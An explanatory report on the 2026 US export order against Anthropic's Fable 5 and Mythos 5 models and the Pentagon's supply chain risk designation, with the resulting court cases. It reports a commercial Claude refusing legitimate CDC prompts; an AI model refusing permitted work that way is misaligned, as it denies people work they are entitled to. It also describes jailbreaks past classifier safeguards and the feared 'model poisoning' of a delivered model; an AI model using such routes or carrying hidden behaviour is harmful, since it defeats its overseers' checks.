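# Government orders restricting foreign access to AI models, and the dispute over labelling AI companies security risks

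## What powers can a government use against an AI developer on security grounds?

In 2026 the United States government used two separate national security powers against Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence (AI) company. After a dispute over contract terms, the Department of Defense labelled the company a supply chain risk and barred its products from military work. A little over three months later, the Department of Commerce ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models, then lifted the order after 18 days. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts under different statutes, winning in one and losing in the other.

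Both powers rest on general laws about trade and government purchasing. The United States has no statute that lets officials approve or refuse an AI model before its release. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a framework for federal oversight of new models, but Just Security pointed out in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that the framework is voluntary. Officials who wanted to act at once against a particular company had to use the older law that came closest to fitting.

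### Models, hosted access and jailbreaks

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Anthropic sells a family of them called Claude. They are large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and then respond to requests in ordinary language. Claude can also work through multi-step tasks with little or no supervision when given access to other software, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's favor.

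The valuable part of such a model is its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and a developer that has given them away has no practical way to get them back. Anthropic keeps the weights on servers and sells hosted access, which lets customers send prompts over the internet and receive the model's answers. Customers never see the weights, the architecture or the source code. This matters a good deal in *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the Commerce Department's order. Some customers use Anthropic's own website and programming tools, and others use cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

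A provider that hosts an AI model can cut off one customer or all of them within hours, wherever they are. This means a government can take a tool away from users on every continent by sending a single letter to an American company.

Since March 2025 the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the government now also calls the Department of War) has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor into Claude once it is running in a national security system. Anthropic therefore cannot cut off the Pentagon's access in the same way it can cut off an ordinary subscriber's.

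Anthropic limits what people can do with Claude in three ways. It trains the model to refuse certain requests. It runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the answer when a request looks dangerous. It also makes customers agree to a usage policy, which is only a contract term. Claude Gov has a lighter version of these limits. Its monitoring safeguard records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and the safeguard cannot intervene. The two courts emphasized different kinds of limits. The California court stressed that Anthropic has no technical way to enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit, which ruled against the company in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), stressed the restrictions inside the model, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

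A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful tasks, while a narrow one works only in specific cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also describes minor jailbreaks. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this over-blocking a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests within that margin, and those answers are unlikely to help anyone do damage.

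Anthropic devised these categories itself, and it has an interest in how people classify each jailbreak. The AI industry has no agreed scale of severity. Anthropic also says that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Its testing before the June 2026 release is consistent with that claim. Outside researchers, working for rewards, spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and did not find one. However, the UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, made progress towards one in a short initial trial.

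On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier fires, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's launch post. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards in Mythos 5 and gave it only to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks and run infrastructure, under the Project Glasswing program.

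If two products differ only in their safeguards, a good enough jailbreak turns the public one into the restricted one. In *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the Center for AI Safety concluded that because Anthropic had itself judged the unprotected version too dangerous to sell openly, an easy way around Fable's safeguards could present the kind of foreseeable risk that brings government intervention in other industries. The argument is sound, but it depends on the jailbreak being broad, and Anthropic denied that the one behind the June order was.

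### Controlling who may receive a technology

An export restriction controls who may receive a technology. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies such restrictions to civilian items with military uses. It does so through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

BIS ordinarily assigns each kind of item to a control category on a list, which exporters check to see whether they need a license. That route was not readily available for model weights in June 2026, because BIS had rescinded the Biden administration rule that would have created a category for them in May 2025. But BIS can also require a single company to get a license for a particular transaction, without making a general rule, by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic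 of June 12, 2026 (the June order) was of this type. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, and calls the extension of export controls to AI models and to access to them unprecedented.

Under the EAR, "export" covers more than shipping something abroad. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organization not formed in the United States. Sharing controlled source code with an engineer on a work visa in San Francisco can therefore be an export. The June order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. It is legally disputed whether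 someone who only types questions into a hosted model receives an export.

The government can tailor a license requirement to particular recipients. On June 26, the Commerce Department wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department made this exception without any change to the model.

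### Controlling what the government buys

A procurement designation controls whether the government and its contractors may buy or use a product. The one at issue here is a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that buying or using a company's product endangers government systems. Laws authorizing these designations are meant to prevent a supplier, or someone with access to it, from sabotaging a product or using it to spy. The D.C. Circuit explained that under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, an agency that has made this finding can refuse to contract with the supplier and bar subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work.

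The phrase "for the agency's work" limits what such a measure can cover. In April 2026 MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, described the label on Anthropic as blocking Pentagon contractors from using its models on defense contracts. A measure of that kind does not cover a contractor's other business. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a much broader ban that would have stopped defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The California court later held that this went beyond what the statute allowed.

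A label can still hurt a company's business well beyond its legal effect, because customers may not want to deal with a company that the government calls a danger. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges refused to suspend the label in April and referred to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company."

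The Pentagon designated Anthropic twice, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation, made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in federal court in California. Challenges to the Section 4713 designation, made under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the 2018 supply chain act, go straight to the D.C. Circuit. Because separate courts handle the two challenges, Anthropic could win one and lose the other, although newspapers generally call the designations a single blacklisting.

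### One company, two powers

Suppose a company in Denver, Larch Systems, sells hosted access to a frontier model. Its customers include a hospital in Toronto, a bank in Ohio and an aircraft maker that builds airliners and military radar planes. Larch has never sold anything to the government directly.

Commerce sends Larch an "is informed" letter requiring a license before any foreign person can have access to the model. The Toronto hospital loses access, and so does a Brazilian programmer on Larch's own staff who is in Denver on a work visa. The Ohio bank may keep using the model if it prevents its foreign employees from doing so. The Pentagon could still sign a contract with Larch, because the letter doesn't cover what the government buys. If Larch cannot tell which of its users are foreign, the only sure way to comply is to switch the model off for everyone, including Americans, as Anthropic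 did in June.

Suppose instead that the Pentagon sends no letter but designates Larch a supply chain risk. The hospital, the bank and the Brazilian programmer are unaffected. The aircraft maker has to stop using Larch's model on the radar planes but can still use it to design airliners. It may decide that keeping the two apart is more trouble than the model is worth and drop Larch altogether. Larch would then lose the customer's civilian business, even though the designation doesn't forbid it.

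The reasons for the two measures can conflict. A government restricts exports of a technology because it is powerful and might help an adversary. It designates a supplier as a security risk because the product might fail or work against its user. An official could believe both about the same model, but would need separate evidence for each. A jailbreak that lets a stranger abroad find software flaws gives the Pentagon very little evidence about whether Larch would tamper with a military system.

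The government also has other powers. On February 27 President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, without waiting for a formal finding about supply chains. Three days earlier Hegseth had warned the company that the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the company's restrictions. The Treasury Department can impose sanctions, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, but Harvard Law Review judged these powers an even weaker basis for the June order than export law.

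### Two departments, two tracks

The Commerce Department and the Pentagon acted separately throughout 2026. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic on June 3. The Commerce Department's order followed on June 12 and ended on June 30, which did not change the Pentagon's designation. On September 3, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) still described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

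The export dispute was over by July. The procurement dispute was not: Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit was still pending when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, assessed its chances on November 20. The main events from July 2025 to the start of December 2026 are these:

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
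| July 2025 | The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million | California court |
| January 9, 2026 | Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause into the Pentagon's AI contracts | California court |
| February 27, 2026 | Trump tells all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces the supply chain label | California court |
| March 3, 2026 | The Pentagon issues the Section 3252 and Section 4713 designations | California court; Anthropic |
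| March 26, 2026 | The California court temporarily blocks the Section 3252 designation | Anthropic |
| April 8, 2026 | The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the Section 4713 designation | Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |
| June 9, 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| June 12, 2026 | The Commerce Department issues the June order; Anthropic suspends both models for all users | Anthropic |
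| June 26, 2026 | The Commerce Department lets listed organizations use Mythos 5 again | Axios |
| June 30, 2026 | The Commerce Department lifts the June order | Anthropic |
| August 27, 2026 | The California court rules against the Section 3252 designation | California court |
| September 25, 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the Section 4713 designation | D.C. Circuit |
| October 13, 2026 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |

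## Why did the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply chain risk?

The Pentagon applied the label after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Both sides accept this account but disagree about why the refusal led to a security label when the Pentagon could have stopped buying the product. The Pentagon says the refusal showed that it could not rely on Anthropic's software. Anthropic says officials were punishing it for arguing with them in public.

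### The contract and the two exceptions

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In its August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave the public. By January 2026 the military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. The terms had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

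For a long time, the two restrictions caused no trouble. While they were in force, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the department. In August, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

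The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person making the decision. The D.C. Circuit, drawing on Anthropic's own filings, said Claude could do this by classifying an object as a military target, determining that the conditions for an attack had been met and launching the strike. Anthropic objected that Claude was not reliable enough and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians, a position it could change if Claude became more reliable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *Statement from Dario Amodei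 on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making such systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

Anthropic also had a reliability concern about mass surveillance, because it thought Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Its main objection, though, was that the law might not prevent such surveillance. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address." An agency might lawfully hold many separate records about people but lack the staff to piece them together, whereas a model could piece them together for millions of people. If the law permits this, the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" wording would not prevent it, so that wording could not satisfy Anthropic.

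The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was more about who sets the limits than about any planned operation. The California court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* also describes the dispute this way, with the Pentagon holding that it, rather than a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

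### From negotiation to ultimatum

Amodei negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Between December 4, 2025 and March 4, 2026, they emailed about the two uses and traded drafts of contract language. The California court called these private exchanges consistently respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to.

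In public the two sides were much less polite. On January 9 Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to include the "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts. One section was titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." News reports then quoted him saying the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars." Amodei published a long essay that month calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and discussed the subject with the New York Times on February 12.

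Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government has not disputed it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable." He added that none of his many other vendors had raised such concerns. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure or that anyone had compromised it.

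He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Alternatively, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude. In a public reply on February 26, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

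### The announcements of February 27

President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, he posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology." He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon. Agencies that relied on its products, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time.

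A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." He said he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, and he called the decision final. He also said that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." The company was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

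Other agencies began to comply the same day. The GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a service it provides to federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. On February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. Within days, the Treasury Department, the State Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs all cut off access or moved to do so. The agencies were following the president's post, and none had found that Claude was dangerous.

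### The formal designations

The legal paperwork came afterwards. Michael made the case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. Hegseth signed the Section 3252 and Section 4713 designations on March 3, and his letters reached the company on March 4. Each letter stated that using Anthropic's products presented a supply chain risk and that the measures were necessary to protect national security. On March 5, the Pentagon announced that it had "officially informed Anthropic leadership," as Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

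In his March 2 memorandum, Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat." But he was still negotiating with the company on the morning of March 4, after Hegseth had signed but before the letters arrived. He emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here," and adding that he was running out of time.

Michael gave four reasons why the risk had grown during the talks:

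- Anthropic insisted on terms that limited the Pentagon more than the law does.
- It asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain."
- It used the negotiations for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press.
- During active military operations, its leaders questioned a use of Claude that the existing contract allowed.

He also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation.

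Two of the four concern specific events, and the evidence for both is thin. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a December 4 meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) denies that the company ever sought such a role. The call would have been needed only for uses that the contract otherwise ruled out, so it would have loosened the restrictions slightly, though an officer might understandably object to phoning a supplier during an operation.

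The complaint about military operations rests on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to another Pentagon software supplier. The California court could not tell from the record whether the executive had raised a moral, legal or technical concern. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before February 27 that the company did not object. The D.C. Circuit took the episode more seriously, describing a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation. By its account, the dispute left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

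### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's basic argument is that military decisions belong to elected leaders and the officers under them, who answer for how the United States fights. A software company that may forbid certain lawful uses of its product has a say in those decisions without that accountability. Commanders also need to know beforehand what a tool will do, and restrictions on "mass surveillance" or "autonomous warfare" are vague enough that the two sides might disagree about them at a critical moment.

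This argument applies even if no one at Anthropic is disloyal. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor that can withhold or alter important technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government at the D.C. Circuit.

The evidence is firmly against Michael's original fear that Anthropic would access a working system and switch Claude off. Anthropic has no backdoor into a model the Pentagon is already running. To update Claude, the company has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using it.

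In court the government relied more on a different fear, that Anthropic might build its moral and policy views into a model before delivering it. This fear is more plausible, because Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow a set of principles and refuse some requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic fixed the problem, and there is no sign that the agency suspected malice, but the episode shows that training meant for the general public can interfere with legitimate government work. Lawfare, a legal publication, accepted that Claude posed real reliability concerns from the government's point of view, but thought Hegseth's measures had serious legal problems.

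However, the two restrictions in dispute were not of this kind. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas asked why Anthropic did not build its limit on autonomous warfare into the model. The company's lawyer replied that this was not currently possible, Courthouse News reported. The limit existed only in the contract. Signing the Pentagon's terms would not have changed Claude's training or any risk that came from it. The refusal could be evidence of the company's motives, and the government ended up arguing that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

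### Anthropic's case

Anthropic says it turned down a contract term, as any supplier may, and threatened no one's systems. It accepts that the Pentagon can choose another vendor and has never asked a court to make the Pentagon buy Claude. In Anthropic's view, the ordinary remedies were enough. The Pentagon could have ended the agreement, declined to sign another, or told its main contractors to replace Claude. It could also have limited the exclusion to projects connected to autonomous weapons or surveillance.

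The company also argues that a saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms without complaint and subverted military software in secret. Anthropic instead announced its objections, repeated them for months and offered to help with the handover to a competitor.

Finally, it points to the government's own conduct. In the same meeting, Hegseth threatened both to declare Claude essential to national security and to call it a risk. He then ordered the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. According to Fortune (2026), the military was using Claude at the time to help process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran.

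The phase-out is weaker evidence than Anthropic suggests, because a military that depends on a tool during a war may be unable to drop it immediately, even if it has good reason to worry about the supplier. Michael's email of March 4 is harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. It suggests that new contract wording would have settled the matter, but new wording would not have protected the Pentagon from a supplier intent on sabotage.

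### What the measures forbade

Four measures were in play by March 4, and they differed a great deal in reach.

| Measure | What had to stop | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's instruction, February 27 | All use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies | Private companies' own dealings with Anthropic |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | All business with Anthropic by any company that does business with the military | The Pentagon's own use of Claude, for up to six months |
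| Section 3252 designation, March 3 | Supplying Anthropic's products for the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Other Pentagon systems, other agencies and contractors' civilian work |
| Section 4713 designation, March 3 | Supplying Anthropic's products to the Pentagon, and contractors' use of them on Pentagon contracts | Other agencies and contractors' other work |

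National security systems include those the military uses for intelligence, for commanding forces and in weapons. The Section 3252 designation does not cover equipment a contractor happens to acquire while carrying out a contract. The Section 4713 designation is broader. Hegseth used every power that statute offers, for every Anthropic product it covers. Such a designation can also lead a council of federal agencies to consider excluding a supplier government-wide.

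The Pentagon cancelled the $200 million agreement. Its chief information officer ordered all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the restriction into current and future contracts. Because the Section 4713 designation is so broad, the California court's order of March 26 did not bring Claude back into military contracts. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic was still excluded after the D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend that designation.

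Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" went far beyond either designation. Under the ban, an airline that flies troops under contract would have had to stop using Claude to answer its passengers' questions. Anthropic replied the same day that he had no legal authority to impose it. When the formal letter came, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

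The government's lawyers eventually conceded that no statute supported the wider ban, but Hegseth never withdrew it. At a hearing in March, the lawyers would not agree to a court order against it and said the Pentagon "will take action as needed." The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher advised in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026) that the ban appeared to exceed the statute but that officials could enforce it informally. The Pentagon has wide freedom in choosing its contractors and could quietly pass over a company that kept working with Anthropic.

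### What the measures cost

Anthropic's sworn statements describe losses that had already happened and forecast much larger ones. The company estimated that it would lose between 50 and 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars." These forecasts assume that all the restrictions would stay in force, including those the California court blocked in March. They are also Anthropic's own estimates, which it submitted to show a judge how much it needed the court's help.

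The losses already under way were smaller but easier to verify. The California court found it undisputed that defense contractors had begun to review their reliance on Claude, and that many were looking to end it. More than one hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. That agency has nothing to do with weapons, so the damage had spread beyond what the two designations required.

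The label also affected contractors. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen. Some had already included work produced with Claude in what they sold to the government, and did not know whether they had to remove it. Others expected to rebuild products to keep their Pentagon contracts.

### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth's January memorandum required every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" clause. Amodei said on February 26 that the Pentagon would deal only with companies that accepted it. A rival signing a new agreement after January would therefore have had to accept the clause, unless the Pentagon made an exception.

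OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal apparently included some kind of "safety layer," which suggests that accepting the clause did not mean giving up every safeguard. In a memo to Anthropic's staff that day, which later leaked, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were telling the public as "just straight up lies." He was writing about a competitor that had just replaced his company, so his description is poor evidence of what OpenAI agreed to.

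The difference between a safety layer and a contractual restriction could be important, because a technical safeguard may stop a model from carrying out a request without giving the supplier any right to object to a lawful operation. The Pentagon could therefore accept the safeguard but refuse to grant that right. Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google still supported the company, filing briefs in a personal capacity at the D.C. Circuit.

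## Why did a California court strike down one designation?

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the Section 3252 designation on August 27, 2026. Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic's conduct did not fit the statute, that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, and that officials had acted to punish the company for criticizing them. She decided the case without a trial because neither side disputed any fact that could change the outcome.

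### What Section 3252 allows

Congress first passed this law as part of the 2011 defense authorization act. A Senate committee worried that suppliers might slip malicious code into military systems as the information technology industry spread around the world. Normally, a company facing a long ban from federal contracts gets advance notice and a chance to respond. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon act without those steps, but only against a particular kind of threat.

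The U.S. Code section *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* defines supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a covered system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise subvert it, in order to spy on it or stop it from working properly. Congress did not define "adversary," and nothing in the statute limits the word to foreigners, though in 2012 the Pentagon described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." The Pentagon had never applied the label to an American company before Anthropic.

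Covered systems are the national security systems described earlier. The secretary of defense, or the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force, can exclude a supplier when buying one of these systems or technology that will go inside one. They can also stop a contractor from using that supplier as a subcontractor.

Before excluding anyone, the secretary must:

1. consult procurement officials or other relevant officials;
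2. put in writing that national security requires the exclusion as a way of reducing the risk, and that no milder measure is reasonably available;
3. notify congressional committees, summarizing the risk assessment and discussing which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not work.

Until December 2024 the statute also required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence and security. Congress removed that requirement, but the Pentagon kept a version of it in its own regulations.

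The secretary may keep the reasons for an exclusion secret if disclosing them would be more dangerous than withholding them. In that case, the law rules out review in a "bid protest" before the Government Accountability Office "or in any Federal court." A bid protest is a complaint about how an agency ran a contract competition. The wording doesn't make clear whether Congress meant to block only bid protests or every kind of lawsuit. Either way, the bar applies only if the secretary has limited disclosure.

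### The lawsuit and the March injunction

Anthropic sued Hegseth, the Pentagon and more than a dozen other agencies on March 9. It claimed that they had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against its speech, and the Fifth by denying it due process. It also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or lack a reasoned basis. Finally, it argued that the president had no legal authority to order every agency to stop using its products.

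The company asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to protect it while the case continued. The company first saw the Pentagon's four-page risk memorandum when the government filed its brief opposing that request.

At the hearing on March 24, the government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all." Asked why Hegseth had announced it, he said, "I don't know." He also agreed that a contractor could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system without breaching the designation, which is odd if the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would plant flaws in military software.

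The government's lawyers argued that the designation was a response to Anthropic's attempt to restrict the military's use of Claude and had nothing to do with the company's open disagreement, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). They said the company could, in theory, update Claude in a way that endangered national security.

Judge Lin granted the injunction on March 26, and her opinion rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* stopped agencies from carrying out the challenged measures while the case continued, but the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still move to other suppliers. Judge Lin required Anthropic to post a bond of only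 $100 because the government had not shown that the injunction would cost it money.

### Whether the court could review the decision

Judge Lin never had to interpret Section 3252's bar on review. The government used the same part of the statute to make a narrower argument, that the Pentagon did not owe Anthropic advance notice because it may keep its reasons secret. She answered that the government had filed its entire record on the court's public docket, so secrecy could not explain its failure to notify the company.

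The government also argued that courts could not review Hegseth's February 27 post under the APA, which covers only final agency actions. An action is final if it completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. The government said only the formal designation met that test. But Hegseth had called his decision final and his ban effective immediately, and the Pentagon could enforce the ban by quietly refusing to hire companies that ignored it. Judge Lin also reasoned that if courts ignored the post because Hegseth lacked the authority to impose the ban, officials could escape review by exceeding their legal authority.

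She found it harder to decide whether Hegseth's instruction in the same post to designate Anthropic was itself final. She left that question open because the designation was unlawful either way.

Another objection was that disputes over contract terminations belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. Judge Lin held that Anthropic was challenging government policies and constitutional violations, which her court could hear.

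### Whether Anthropic fit the definition

Emil Michael argued in his risk memorandum that Anthropic's restrictions would give the company "an operational veto" and that this met the statutory definition. Judge Lin disagreed because she read the definition as covering secret acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and the Pentagon could read and refuse them.

In its later briefs, the government argued that Anthropic's hostile public statements, and its questions about how the military used Claude, showed that the company might resort to sabotage if it did not get its way. This argument fits the statute better than Michael's does, because the statute covers what an adversary "may" do and does not require sabotage to have happened already.

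Judge Lin objected that the government had not connected Anthropic's behavior to the sabotage it predicted. Many technology suppliers could hide something harmful in an update if they wanted to, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The only remaining grounds for suspecting Anthropic were its questions and its public explanation of its refusal. If these were enough, the Pentagon could designate any supplier it found difficult, and the limits in the statute would be meaningless. The government asked the court for the most deferential review, arguing that predicting supply chain risk was the Pentagon's specialty. Lin replied that even the greatest deference could not make up for the lack of any concrete reason to suspect sabotage.

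The judge did not decide whether an American company can ever be an "adversary." In March she assumed that one could, and in August she ruled on what Anthropic had done. The Pentagon might still be able to use Section 3252 against an American supplier if it had evidence that the supplier was planning sabotage.

### The evidence of sabotage

The government changed its account of the danger during the case. On March 17 Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. After Anthropic gave sworn evidence that it had no access to deployed models, Michael dropped the claim in his next declaration, a week later. The government later said real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern. Its remaining fear was "model poisoning," meaning that Anthropic might secretly train harmful behavior into a new version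 before delivering it.

Before approving a new version, however, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run these tests. The government argued that AI models are too opaque for anyone to be sure of spotting a hidden change, but it offered no evidence that the tests would miss one. It also did not claim that its own audit of Anthropic's existing software had found anything malicious.

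Judge Lin therefore had evidence from only one side. She did not find that testing catches every hidden behavior in a language model, and the government might do better in a future case if it presents expert evidence about what such tests miss.

She also concluded that the Pentagon's reasons looked like a pretext. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael dated his memorandum the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal papers on Tuesday. The only earlier document offered in support was a vendor's background report, which contained no evidence of the risks the Pentagon described. The government cited *Biden v. Texas*, a 2022 Supreme Court decision that allows an official to start with a preferred outcome. But the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering its decision.

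The government's later dealings with Anthropic also weakened the government's case. In April the company began offering an earlier Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. The government gave the court no evidence explaining why it would want help from a suspected saboteur, though officials might have thought the model valuable enough to justify some risk.

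### The missing steps

Hegseth stated in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed which measures he had considered. He sent six identical notices to congressional committees, and none contained the discussion the statute requires.

An obvious alternative was to remove Claude through ordinary purchasing rules, with the help Anthropic had offered. The government said this would not cover cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor. Judge Lin replied that Michael had not raised that problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers barred from federal work.

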